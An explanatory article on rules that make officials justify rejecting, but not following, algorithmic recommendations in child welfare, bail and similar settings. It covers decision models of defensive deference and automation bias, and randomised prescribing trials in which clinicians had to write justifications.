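# Asymmetric Burdens of Justification: Overriding and Following Algorithmic Recommendations

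## What is an asymmetric justification rule?

Many public bodies give their staff software that analyzes the records on a case and recommends an action, such as investigating a family, detaining a defendant, or stopping a benefit. Staff still make the decision and may reject the recommendation. An asymmetric justification rule makes rejecting it more work, or riskier, than following it. Officials who reject a recommendation must write down a reason, get a supervisor to sign, or expect an audit, while those who follow it do nothing further. The rule may be written in a policy manual, or it may exist only as a text box that opens when an official rejects the recommendation but not when they accept it.

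Dana, an invented caseworker, screens reports of child neglect for a county. A tool recommends investigating two of them. She has read the first file and agrees, so she clicks "accept" and the file closes. She disagrees on the second because she has spoken to the caller and suspects that the report is another move in a custody fight. She clicks "reject" and is asked to choose from eight reasons. None fits, so she picks "other", types a four-sentence explanation, and sends the file to her supervisor, who has to sign it. She has a week to take back the rejection, but had only until midnight to take back the acceptance. At the end of the month, a sheet showing each screener's number of rejections is sent round. Nobody can tell later from the first file whether she read it.

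Dana's software is a composite, but such rules exist. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials who use IPIC, a UK Home Office tool that recommends migrants for immigration decisions and enforcement, must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

### Terms

A recommendation is the action or category that a tool proposes for a case, as distinct from the score underneath it. In child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, the Family Screening Tool uses administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the risk that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes how county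 policy converts some scores into recommendations. A score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household, sets the software's default to "screen in", which means investigate. A score of 1 to 12 sets it to "screen out" if every child is at least seven. Reports that meet neither condition come with only the score.

A number can act as a recommendation even without explicit advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a doctor who reads a high risk score as advice to order a test. If she skips the test, she may feel that she has gone against that advice.

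Following a recommendation means deciding as the tool recommends, whether the official never opened the file, studied it and agreed, or studied it, disagreed and gave in. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that officials follow, and the override rate is the remainder. Because the acceptance rate counts all three kinds of official, it is little evidence of how much thought they gave each case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed it in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in a good tool, but that it also raises doubts about how much independent judgement the officers exercised.

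An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. It is upward if the official treats the person as riskier than the tool rated them, and downward if the official treats them as less risky. Dana's decision in the second file is a downward override. A judge who detains a defendant the tool recommended releasing makes an upward one.

Decisions about risk can go wrong in two ways. A missed harm is a failure to act when harm follows, as when a county screens out a report about a child who then ends up in hospital. A needless intervention is an action taken when no harm would have followed, such as jailing a defendant who would have turned up for trial and committed no crime. An office that acts more readily will have fewer missed harms and more needless interventions, unless it also gets better at telling which cases would lead to harm. How many errors of one kind to accept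 to avoid the other is a question of policy.

### The forms that the burden takes

The least demanding form of justification is picking a reason from a menu. This takes the official a few seconds and lets managers count how often each reason is given, but the counts are only as good as the menu, and an official in a hurry will pick the first reason listed. Free text takes longer, but it produces a statement in the official's own words that a lawyer or an inspector may read years later.

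A supervisor's approval adds delay, and the official has to persuade somebody. Allegheny County used this form when it introduced its tool in 2016. The software labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory screen-in", and a call worker could screen one out only with a supervisor's approval, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain. (The label is misleading, since supervisors could and did approve exceptions.)

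Automatic referral to audit requires nothing extra from the official on the day, but it affects her decision because she knows that a stranger may review this file and probably won't review the others. Individual override statistics work in a similar way but over months, because the total matters more than any single override. They can also affect a whole office. Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers had formal authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher up, which placed a burden on advisers that did not appear on their screens.

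Different time limits for changing one's mind are easy to overlook. Dana has a week to accept a recommendation after rejecting it, but only until midnight to reject one after accepting it, so changes of mind will mostly be in the tool's favor. There may be an innocent reason for this, since an accepted recommendation might trigger a letter or a home visit that can't be undone, while a rejected one leaves things as they were. Whatever the reason, the effect on the final tally of decisions is the same.

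Managers have reasons to want officials to explain overrides. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, before the county had its tool, call screeners screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. An office that buys a tool to reduce such inconsistency will want to know why someone departs from it, and the answers may expose a fault in the tool. Requiring reasons only for overrides also reduces paperwork. If officials follow 95 recommendations in 100, they must write five explanations, rather than the hundred required by a rule that covers every decision. Perhaps for that reason, the asymmetry can look unremarkable. The EDPS, in a document that repeatedly warns about hollow human review, notes that operators might need to explain rejecting an output but does not mention explaining approval. By contrast, *Data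 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes documented reasons for both agreement and disagreement among its remedies for over-reliance.

### Burdens in one direction and in both

Some rules require a justification for every override, while others require one only for upward overrides or only for downward ones. This difference affects which errors an office makes.

Under Allegheny County's original approval rule, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a high-scoring family, but the rule set no matching condition for investigating a low-scoring one. Such a rule sends some doubtful cases to investigation that workers would otherwise have screened out, which means fewer missed harms and more needless interventions. A county may well want that, but the rule changes the balance between the two errors without changing the tool, so anyone who looks only at the model's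 thresholds will not see the change.

A rule that requires justification for departing from the tool in either direction pushes every decision towards the tool's recommendation, so the office adopts the tool's errors in both directions. Allegheny County's newer defaults apply in both directions, although intake supervisors can override either one and, according to the county, regularly do.

A rule worded the same way for both kinds of departure from a recommendation may still burden one more than the other. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that institutions seldom punish the two alike. A doctor who orders a test against the tool's advice and finds nothing may have some trouble with an insurer. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. The same request for a justification would seem much more threatening to the second doctor.

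### What each decision leaves on file

Suppose a rule like the one in Dana's office, and suppose that events later show whether the decision was right. There are four possibilities.

| | The decision proves right | The decision proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The official followed** | The recommendation, the official's name and the time of the click. Nobody has cause to reopen the file. | The same three entries. An investigator finds no reasoning of the official's to examine. |
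| **The official overrode** | A written reason, a supervisor's signature and one more override in the statistics. The file is evidence of a fault in the tool, if anyone reads it. | The same reason and signature, beside a recommendation that would have been right. An investigator can go through the reason line by line. |

The errors in the two cells on the right may have done equal damage. After a wrong override, the investigator has a written justification to criticise, and she reads it knowing how the case ended. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a similar difficulty in evaluating judges. Reviewers are supposed to assess the reasoning in an opinion and ignore the outcome, but they know more about the outcome than the judge did, and this may affect how they assess the reasoning.

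When an official wrongly accepts a recommendation, the investigator can see only who accepted it and when. She cannot tell whether the official missed a warning sign, saw it and kept quiet, or never opened the file. This makes it as hard to fix the tool as to assign blame. If forty officials doubt the same kind of recommendation but follow it anyway, the people who maintain the tool see forty acceptances and conclude that it is working.

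The table also makes the situation look better than it is, because events do not always show who was right. Missed harms tend to come to light, but needless interventions often do not, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done outside or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. This problem is less severe in child welfare than in bail, since an investigation that finds nothing at least leaves a trace. The right-hand column therefore fills up mostly with missed harms, while needless interventions stay largely in the left-hand column because nobody has shown them to be wrong. When a harm is missed, the file contains the official's reasons if she overrode the score downward, but none if she followed a low score.

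### Automation bias and defensive deference

Two quite different things can make an official follow a bad recommendation.

Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight when judging a case. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, defines it as replacing vigilant reasoning with an automated recommendation, a definition that goes back to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, the person fails to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, Dana sees a low score and overlooks the line about a bruise. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, Dana opens an investigation although a note in the file shows that the tool has mixed up two families with the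 same surname. In both cases she believes she is deciding correctly.

Defensive deference means following a recommendation despite doubting it, because departing from it would take more effort or bring more blame. The official has judged the case well enough but signs a decision that doesn't match that judgment. The EDPS treats this as a lack of real authority, separate from automation bias, and observes that operators may avoid overriding because they fear the consequences, especially if the recommendation later proves correct. Allegheny County's summary of research reports something similar from interviews with screeners, some of whom felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

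McLaughlin and Spiess's model makes the same division. A recommendation can change what a decision-maker believes about a case, as in automation bias. It can also change her preferences by making an error more painful when it follows an override, as in defensive deference.

These problems need different remedies. The best-studied countermeasure to over-reliance, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, although they like and trust such designs less. The EDPS adds training on real system failures, which research has shown can reduce automation bias. Neither does much for an official who already knows that the tool is wrong. Suppose Dana must record her own view before the recommendation appears. She writes "no investigation", the tool proposes one, and she still faces the same menu, supervisor and monthly sheet. If she then gives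 way, that doesn't prove she was afraid, because she may also have learned something from the tool, which has records that she lacks. Removing the menu and the sheet would help her, but not a colleague who overlooked the bruise and so has no disagreement to express.

A remedy for automation bias might even make the other problem worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that social accountability, having to answer to others for one's decisions, reduces automation bias. An asymmetric justification rule makes officials answer mainly for overrides. It may make them more alert, but it also gives them a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

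### Three claims about these rules

The case against asymmetric justification rules consists of three claims, which could be true or false separately.

One claim about these rules is that, with the same tool and the same cases, officials accept more recommendations when they have to justify rejecting one. This alone would not make a rule bad, because accepting a recommendation improves the decision when the tool is right and the official would have been wrong.

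Another claim is that the rules concentrate blame on people who depart from the tool's advice. Testing it would require comparing people's reactions to the same mistake made with the tool's backing and against its advice, then finding out whether real inquiries and employers react the same way.

The remaining claim is that the rules protect officials who follow a flawed tool. This needs separate evidence from the previous claim, because officials who follow the tool may still attract a lot of blame, even if those who override it attract more. The EDPS warns that when automated systems fail, the person operating them often gets the blame. An official whose only record of a decision is a click has little to show in her defence.

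## How can a small cost of disagreeing change decisions?

Having to fill in a text box won't change the mind of a caseworker who is sure that a family is safe, but a small cost like this may sway one who is nearly undecided. McLaughlin and Spiess's model can be used to work out which cases a given cost will change. In its main version, an official incurs the cost only if she overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong. In a simpler variant, she incurs it for every override, right or wrong.

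### The line between intervening and not

The official has to choose between intervening and leaving a case alone, without knowing whether harm will follow. She estimates the probability of harm, p, using information available to both her and the tool, such as earlier reports, and information only she has, such as how the caller sounded. She also takes account of the recommendation, since the tool may have records she can't see. Because p already includes what she can learn from the recommendation, anything else that pushes her towards following it must be something other than evidence about harm.

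Suppose that a needless intervention costs 1 and a missed harm costs 3. If she intervenes, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is 1 − p. If she leaves the case alone, her expected cost is 3p. She should intervene when

3p > 1 − p, so 4p > 1, so p > 25%.

The office would choose the same cutoff, because the basic model assumes that the official and the office agree on how bad each error is.

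### A flat cost for every override

Now charge the official 0.2 for every override. When the tool recommends intervening, leaving the case alone is an override, so it costs her 3p + 0.2. She intervenes when

3p + 0.2 > 1 − p, so 4p > 0.8, so p > 20%.

When the tool recommends leaving the case alone, intervening is the override, and it costs her 1 − p + 0.2. She intervenes when

3p > 1.2 − p, so 4p > 1.2, so p > 30%.

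Below 20% she leaves the case alone and above 30% she intervenes, whatever the tool recommends. Between the two she follows its recommendation. The width of this band is twice the cost of an override divided by the sum of the two error costs (0.4 divided by 4), so doubling the cost of an override doubles the width.

Dana, the invented caseworker, thinks a report has a 15% chance of being serious. The tool recommends investigating, so she supposes it has picked up something in the records and raises her estimate to 22%. That is still under the 25% threshold, so she thinks the recommendation is wrong. But leaving the family alone would now cost her 0.86 (0.66 for the risk of missed harm plus 0.2 for the form), while investigating would cost 0.78. She therefore investigates, so a cost of 0.2 was enough to produce defensive deference.

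The flat cost stands for the time spent on the menu, the explanation and the wait for a supervisor. Those few minutes can count for a fifth as much as a needless investigation, which can be dreadful for a family, because the official compares the form with the share of the family's trouble that she herself feels, and that may be small. If she has forty files waiting, the form also takes time from the other thirty-nine. A heavy caseload probably also widens the effect because an official who has skimmed a file is less likely to be sure about it, so more of her estimates will fall inside the band.

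In this version, Dana's choice costs the office 0.78 where the better choice would have cost 0.66. By changing a decision, the form can add at most 0.2 to the office's cost. But if the form's flat cost were more than 1, Dana would investigate a family she knew to be safe, just to avoid filling it in.

Time pressure can make people more likely to accept a tool's recommendation even when there is no rule about overrides. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept a machine's answer or work the problem out herself, which takes effort. She accepts when the machine's chance of being right exceeds her own chance minus an allowance for the effort. The allowance is the effort cost divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort cost is 0.2, the allowance is ten percentage points,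 so she would accept the answers of a machine that is right 80% of the time even if she would be right 89% of the time on her own.

Here the effort goes into examining the case, whereas the form takes effort only if Dana disagrees. The two burdens can add up, though neither model includes both. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, Dana would spot the mistake by reading the file, and correcting it saves 2. Reading is then worth 0.2 per file on average. If each correction also takes 0.2 worth of paperwork, reading is worth only 0.18. If reading a file takes 0.19 worth of effort, it is worthwhile only without the form.

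### An extra loss when an override proves wrong

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main version, an override that turns out well costs nothing. An official pays extra only when she departs from the recommendation and is wrong, which is a fair description of blame. Suppose that the extra loss is 2, for either kind of error. When the tool recommends intervening, a missed harm now costs her 3 + 2 = 5, so she intervenes when

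5p > 1 − p, so 6p > 1, so p > about 17%.

When the tool recommends leaving the case alone, a needless intervention costs her 1 + 2 = 3, so she intervenes when

3p > 3(1 − p), so 6p > 3, so p > 50%.

Dana now follows the recommendation whenever she puts the chance of harm between 17% and 50%. The range is lopsided because blame of 2 triples the cost of a needless investigation but adds only two thirds to the cost of missing harm. Some of the resulting decisions are bad. Suppose that Dana puts the chance of harm at 45% and the tool recommends no investigation. Leaving the family alone would cost her 1.35 on average, and investigating would cost her 1.65, mostly because she would be blamed if she found nothing. So she leaves the family alone, although the office would have been 0.8 better off on average if she had investigated. That loss is far bigger than any the form could cause in a single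 case.

In practice, decision-makers may face blame for only one kind of error, and the extra loss may not come from an institution. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same formulas from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more keenly than gains. If the recommendation is the reference point, an error that the tool would have avoided hurts more than one it would also have made, even if nobody finds out. The last row of the table assumes that losses weigh twice as much as gains.

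| What an override costs the official | When the tool recommends intervening, she intervenes above | When the tool recommends leaving the case alone, she intervenes above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 every time | 20% | 30% |
| 2, if it proves wrong | 17% | 50% |
| 2, only if it leads to a missed harm | 17% | 25% |
| Private regret: losses weigh double | 14% | 40% |

If the last row is right, staff in an office that scrapped its override form would still sometimes defer to recommendations for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. Evidence on this is scarce, but Albright's finding that recommendations changed how Kentucky bail judges weighed risk fits the idea that a recommendation can change the consequences a decision-maker faces for an error, as well as how likely they think an error is.

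In an extreme case, an official knows that a tool is no better than a coin toss, so its recommendations don't change her estimates. With an extra loss of 2, she would still let the tool decide every case between 17% and 50%, and she would do better without it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that a recommendation can be worse than none when overriding it carries a penalty. Without the penalty, this can't happen in their model, because an official can always ignore useless advice.

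### Being wrong in company

The blame in this model is a number, and it could arise even if bosses are fair. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model in which managers copy each other's investments to protect their reputations, even though the employers who judge them are reasonable.

In the model that Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) describe in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Some managers are good at reading the evidence and others are in effect guessing, but none of them knows which kind she is. Employers later see what each manager chose and how the investment turned out, and revise their opinion of both. The managers care only about that opinion. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that good managers tend to be misled by the same things. Two managers who make the same mistake may therefore both be good but unlucky,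 while if they choose differently, it is more likely that at least one was guessing. So the second manager has a reason to copy the first even when her own evidence points the other way.

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying usually happens even without this assumption. Suppose that an investment has a 60% chance of succeeding and that each manager's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first manager invests, which reveals that her evidence was good. The second manager's evidence is bad. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he again puts the chance of success at 60%. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, investing would lose his employer 0.2 on average. He still invests, because the market judges him on whether he is right, not on how much he gains or loses, and investing is more likely to be right than not.

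An official with a tool is always in the second manager's position. The comparison is loose because a tool has no career to protect, but a supervisor who knows that the tool is usually right can draw the same inference about anyone who departs from it and gets it wrong. An official who errs by following the tool errs alongside every colleague who followed it on similar cases, so none of them looks especially incompetent. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly argue that a manager can explain a disappointing recruit more easily if every indication was favorable than if an algorithm advised against hiring the person.

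A later model, in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, partly because their reputation softens the consequences if things go badly. If that carries over to public offices, a respected veteran will override an algorithm's recommendation more readily than a new recruit will, even if the veteran is not the better judge of the case.

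People also copy each other when earlier decisions together provide stronger evidence than what they know themselves, which makes copying sensible. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this statistical herding with reputational herding.

### Giving fewer recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess's remedies change the recommendations without changing the penalties. One is to reduce how often the tool makes the recommendation that officials are afraid to override. If officials fear missing a harm after the tool recommended intervening, the tool should recommend intervening in fewer cases than it would if it made the decisions itself.

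This does not mislead officials, because in the model they know what rule the tool uses. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) study a designer who does distort the advice, to steer a decision-maker whose aims or perceptions differ from the designer's. In one example, a loan manager underrates high probabilities, so the software displays a 94% chance of repayment when the true figure is 80%, and he acts as if it were 80%. Once the decision-maker knows about the manipulation and responds strategically, the algorithm can convey only a range rather than an exact figure.

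The other remedy is for the tool to make no recommendation in some cases, usually those where it is least sure. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, an official and a tool each see half of the evidence, scored from 0 to 1, and harm follows if the two scores add up to at least 1. With no penalties, the best tool that must always recommend something switches from "leave alone" to "intervene" at a score of one half. If it may also stay neutral, it does so between one third and two thirds. Neutral cases help even without penalties, since three messages carry more information than two. They help more when officials fear missing a harm after ignoring the tool's advice to intervene, because an official who has received no advice can't go against it. Both cut-offs then move up, so the tool recommends intervening less often.

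McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with a neutral option, some way of giving recommendations always does at least as well as both the tool alone and the official alone. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an office could meet it by choosing the better of two policies. If the tool never recommends anything, the official decides exactly as well as she would without it. If the tool always recommends its best guess, decisions are at least as good as the tool's own, because an official who finds overriding burdensome will do so only when she expects a real improvement. In some offices the first policy would be better, which would mean switching the tool off.

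The proof also requires that errors in neutral cases carry no extra penalty. It would fail in an office where officials had to explain after a missed harm why they hadn't sought a second opinion when the tool was unsure. Dropping the recommendation but leaving the risk score on the screen, as Allegheny County does for its middle group of reports, doesn't make a case neutral if officials read the score as advice.

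When officials do read scores as advice, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding the middling scores as well. This removes information, so without penalties it could only make decisions worse. It helps when the distortion it removes is larger than the value of the lost information. What officials infer from a missing score also matters. To guarantee results at least as good as the tool's own, a score right on the 25% line must raise the cost of both errors in the same proportion or not at all. Doubling the costs from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6 would keep the line at 25%, but doubling only the cost of a missed harm would lower it to 14%. Guaranteeing results at least as good as the official would get on her own requires a similar condition on the risk that the shared information alone would suggest.

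McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested some of these ideas in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. In their online experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions and earned a $2 bonus if one decision, picked at random, was correct. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Using either piece of information perfectly would give the right answer 76% of the time.

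People without recommendations made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With an algorithm that recommended the most likely answer for each personality type, they reached 76.2%, about what the algorithm would have achieved alone. When the algorithm gave no recommendation for two of the five types, they reached 78.8%. The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that ignored engineers, whom people could judge for themselves, and recommended whatever was best for the other applicants. Following all of its recommendations would have been less accurate than following all of the first algorithm's, but people overrode them more often, and mostly when the recommendation was wrong.

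That is good evidence that the most accurate recommendations aren't always the most useful ones. It is weaker evidence for withholding recommendations, because the best algorithm always made one, although an algorithm that combined both ideas did about as well (80.1%). Participants could override the algorithm without filling in a form or answering to a supervisor, so the experiment can't show whether such designs would still work under an asymmetric justification rule.

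The 2024 paper also considers a designer who knows only how people decided before the tool arrived and how those cases turned out. This designer should recommend the opposite of people's usual decision in the kinds of cases where they are wrong often enough to make reversing it worthwhile, and make no recommendation otherwise. This rule assumes that people are at least as likely to follow the tool when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. A large penalty for overriding the tool undermines this assumption, because people will also follow the tool when they would have been right.

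### When an asymmetric rule would help

In the basic model, a cost on overrides never improves decisions. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that an official's estimates are accurate and that she wants what the office wants. If both hold, anything that moves her away from her own choice makes the decision worse. A defender of such rules has to reject one of those assumptions, and there are decent reasons to do so.

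McLaughlin and Spiess note that a penalty for overriding may help when officials weigh errors differently from their office. Suppose Dana fears a scandal and counts a missed harm as 5, while the office counts it as 3. She will investigate whenever the risk, p, is above one sixth, or about 17%. Now suppose she must fill in a form, a burden she counts as 0.5, only when she investigates against the tool's advice. She will then do so when 5p > 1.5 − p, which means when p is above 25%, the office's own threshold. But the penalty has to apply to the decision she makes too readily. If the office had required the form for leaving families alone, she would have become even more cautious.

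Officials may also misjudge the risk. The model assumes that they know how much to learn from a recommendation, but McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that in practice officials may not. Dana put the risk in the earlier report at 22% after seeing the recommendation to investigate, but she might have arrived at 30% if she had given the tool's records their proper weight. The form makes her investigate, and this time it corrects a mistake. From what she can see, she cannot tell this case from the earlier one. The rule does good if, among the decisions it changes, the tool is right often enough to outweigh the cases where the official was right. That depends on whether officials' overrides are usually mistakes.

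An office can't tell whether the rule improves decisions from the overrides that still happen under it. With a flat cost of 0.2, Dana overrides only when she expects to save more than 0.2, so the weakest overrides disappear and the average quality of overrides goes up. This would happen even if the rule made decisions worse overall.

Finally, the models hold the tool fixed and treat a written reason only as a cost. In a real office, reasons might help someone repair the tool, although the only ones recorded would come from officials who disagreed strongly enough to write them. Writing a reason might also lead an official to reread the file and find something that changes her estimate, but in the model p does not change when she fills in the form.

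## What do experiments find when people must give reasons for departing?

The models above predict that even a small burden on disagreeing will sway officials who are nearly undecided. Testing this requires comparing how often people follow a tool when they can disagree without giving a reason and how often similar people follow it when they must write one. Much of the evidence on the first condition comes from students and Dutch survey participants, while the best evidence on the second comes from doctors.

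### How far people defer when disagreeing is free

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, which suggests that they did not give machines special weight.

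The second experiment repeated this test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes.

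The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants wary of this kind of advice. If they are right, the result may not apply to offices that have had no such scandal.

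These findings have two limits. The experiments compared deference to a machine with deference to a person, so a null result means that participants treated the two alike, and they may have deferred too much to both. Participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas a screener with forty files has to look for it.

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right but missed a few events. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to about 97% of the same events. Nobody had asked the students to justify their responses. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concludes that most research suggests people can't reliably do what oversight policies require.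 An office that scrapped its override form therefore can't count on its staff to start catching most of the tool's errors.

### A demand for reasons in primary care

The closest randomised test of a one-sided demand for reasons concerns antibiotic prescribing, not algorithms that score people. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tried to stop clinicians from prescribing antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and other respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial ran for 18 months and covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

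The researchers tested three interventions. The first was a prompt that asked clinicians for a written justification when they ordered an antibiotic against the guideline. The justification went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it, and if the clinician left the box empty, the record would show that no justification had been given. The second intervention suggested alternative treatments on the screen, and the third was a monthly email comparing clinicians' prescribing with that of the best performers. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three, so that they could compare each intervention with its absence.

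Only clinicians who ordered an antibiotic saw the prompt, and they could avoid giving a reason by cancelling the order. The same was true in a smaller pilot by Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*.

| Practices | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | At month 18 | Fall beyond that of the control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
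| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The written justification prompt had the largest effect, but the control practices improved by 11 points without any intervention, more than the seven points the prompt added. All the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew they were in a study. An office that introduced such a rule and only compared rates before and after would have credited the rule with all 18 points.

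The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that clinicians may already know the guidelines, in which case more education would do little. Having to explain their decisions where colleagues can see might influence them instead. This accountability is closer to the extra loss for a bad override in McLaughlin and Spiess's model than to the fixed effort of filling in a form, though the prompt imposed both.

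Results from after the trial fit this account. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) covers the 12 months after the same team ended the interventions. In the practices that had used the justification prompt, inappropriate prescribing climbed back to 10.2%. The control practices had meanwhile drifted down to 11.8%, so little of the difference remained. The practices that had received peer comparisons rose only to 6.3%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers thought peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Typing reasons doesn't seem to have done that. If it had changed how clinicians thought about respiratory infections, more of the effect would probably have lasted after the prompt was removed.

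Strong pressure against prescribing may also have left some infections untreated. The researchers counted patients who came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was about 0.4% in the control practices and about 1.4% in the practices that had both the justification prompt and peer comparison, the only combination with a significantly higher rate.

### How a guideline prompt differs from a risk score

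The experimental setting differs from a child welfare office in several ways, so the seven points are not a good estimate of what an override form does there.

The trial counted only visits where the guideline said antibiotics were inappropriate, and it excluded patients whose other conditions might have justified them. Nearly every departure in these visits is a mistake, so reducing departures improves care. But even a good risk score will be wrong about many families, so some overrides will be mistakes and others will be the corrections that caseworkers are there to make. A fall in overrides could therefore mean fewer mistakes, fewer corrections, or both.

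The prompted clinician could also get the decision right easily, because she knew why the guideline advised against antibiotics and could check whether her patient was an exception. Dana usually sees a score or a proposed action without the calculation behind it, so she has to justify rejecting it without knowing the reasons for it.

Finally, the clinician had already made her decision when the prompt appeared, whereas an official normally sees a risk tool's recommendation before deciding. Because the antibiotic trial left out a tool's influence on what an official believes, it tests the burden of departing more cleanly but is a poorer guide to the total influence of a tool with a form attached.

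### The same demand applied to opioids

Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, adopted the written justification in a trial on opioid prescribing. The trial covered 48 primary care practices in Pennsylvania and Utah and 22,616 patients with new back, joint or muscle pain or headaches. None of the patients had received an opioid prescription in the previous year. Opioids are rarely the right treatment for such patients, but clinicians often prescribe them.

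Every clinician who entered an opioid prescription for one of these patients saw an alert with a short guideline, and the control practices received only this alert. In a second group of practices, clinicians also had to type a justification that they knew would be visible in the record. Clinicians in a third group instead received monthly emails comparing them with other clinicians, and those in a fourth group had both the justification requirement and the emails. This design isolates the effect of requiring a reason better than the antibiotic trial did, because the control clinicians saw the same advice.

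Clinicians prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the control practices, 3.6% where they had to write a reason, 2.6% where they received the emails and 1.9% where both applied. In the pooled groups, the rate was 2.9% with the requirement to write a reason and 3.4% without it. After adjusting for differences between practices and health systems, the researchers estimated that the requirement cut the odds of a prescription by about a quarter. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase, so the requirement may have had no effect. The emails cut the odds by 40%, which was statistically significant.

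The result is uncertain because few patients received an opioid, and a modest effect would be hard to detect with so few prescriptions to prevent. The researchers had expected about 20% of patients to receive one, but only 3.1% did, because all three health systems were already running campaigns against opioid prescribing. The email result is odd because the difference was about as large before the first email went out. Clinicians may have changed their habits in anticipation, or the practices may have differed from the start.

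Across all four groups, clinicians who saw the alert went ahead with the prescription 88% of the time (394 of 447 recorded alerts), and only 3% opened the linked menu of other treatments. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had made up their minds before they typed the order. If so, few of them were in the earlier model's band where a small added burden matters. But the recorded alerts account for only a little over half of the 703 prescriptions, and they can't show how many clinicians never began an order because they expected the alert.

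The committees that controlled the record software asked the researchers not to mark a blank box as a missing justification, so leaving it empty was less embarrassing in this trial than in the antibiotic trial. This may partly explain the weaker effect. The researchers could not test whether clinicians avoided the alert by entering a different diagnosis, which is another way a rule can improve the statistics without improving the decisions.

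Other evidence from medicine is consistent with this but separates the causes less well. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review with searches up to January 2026, found eight randomised trials on children's respiratory infections. Interventions that included accountability or feedback on performance reduced or improved prescribing more consistently than the rest, but the trials differed too much to combine into one estimate. In a larger trial led by Stephen Persell, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024), alerts in 60 clinics reduced unneeded prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 patients a year compared with education alone. The alerts also warned of harms and described what other clinicians do, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from making clinicians accountable.

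### What people type when the software insists

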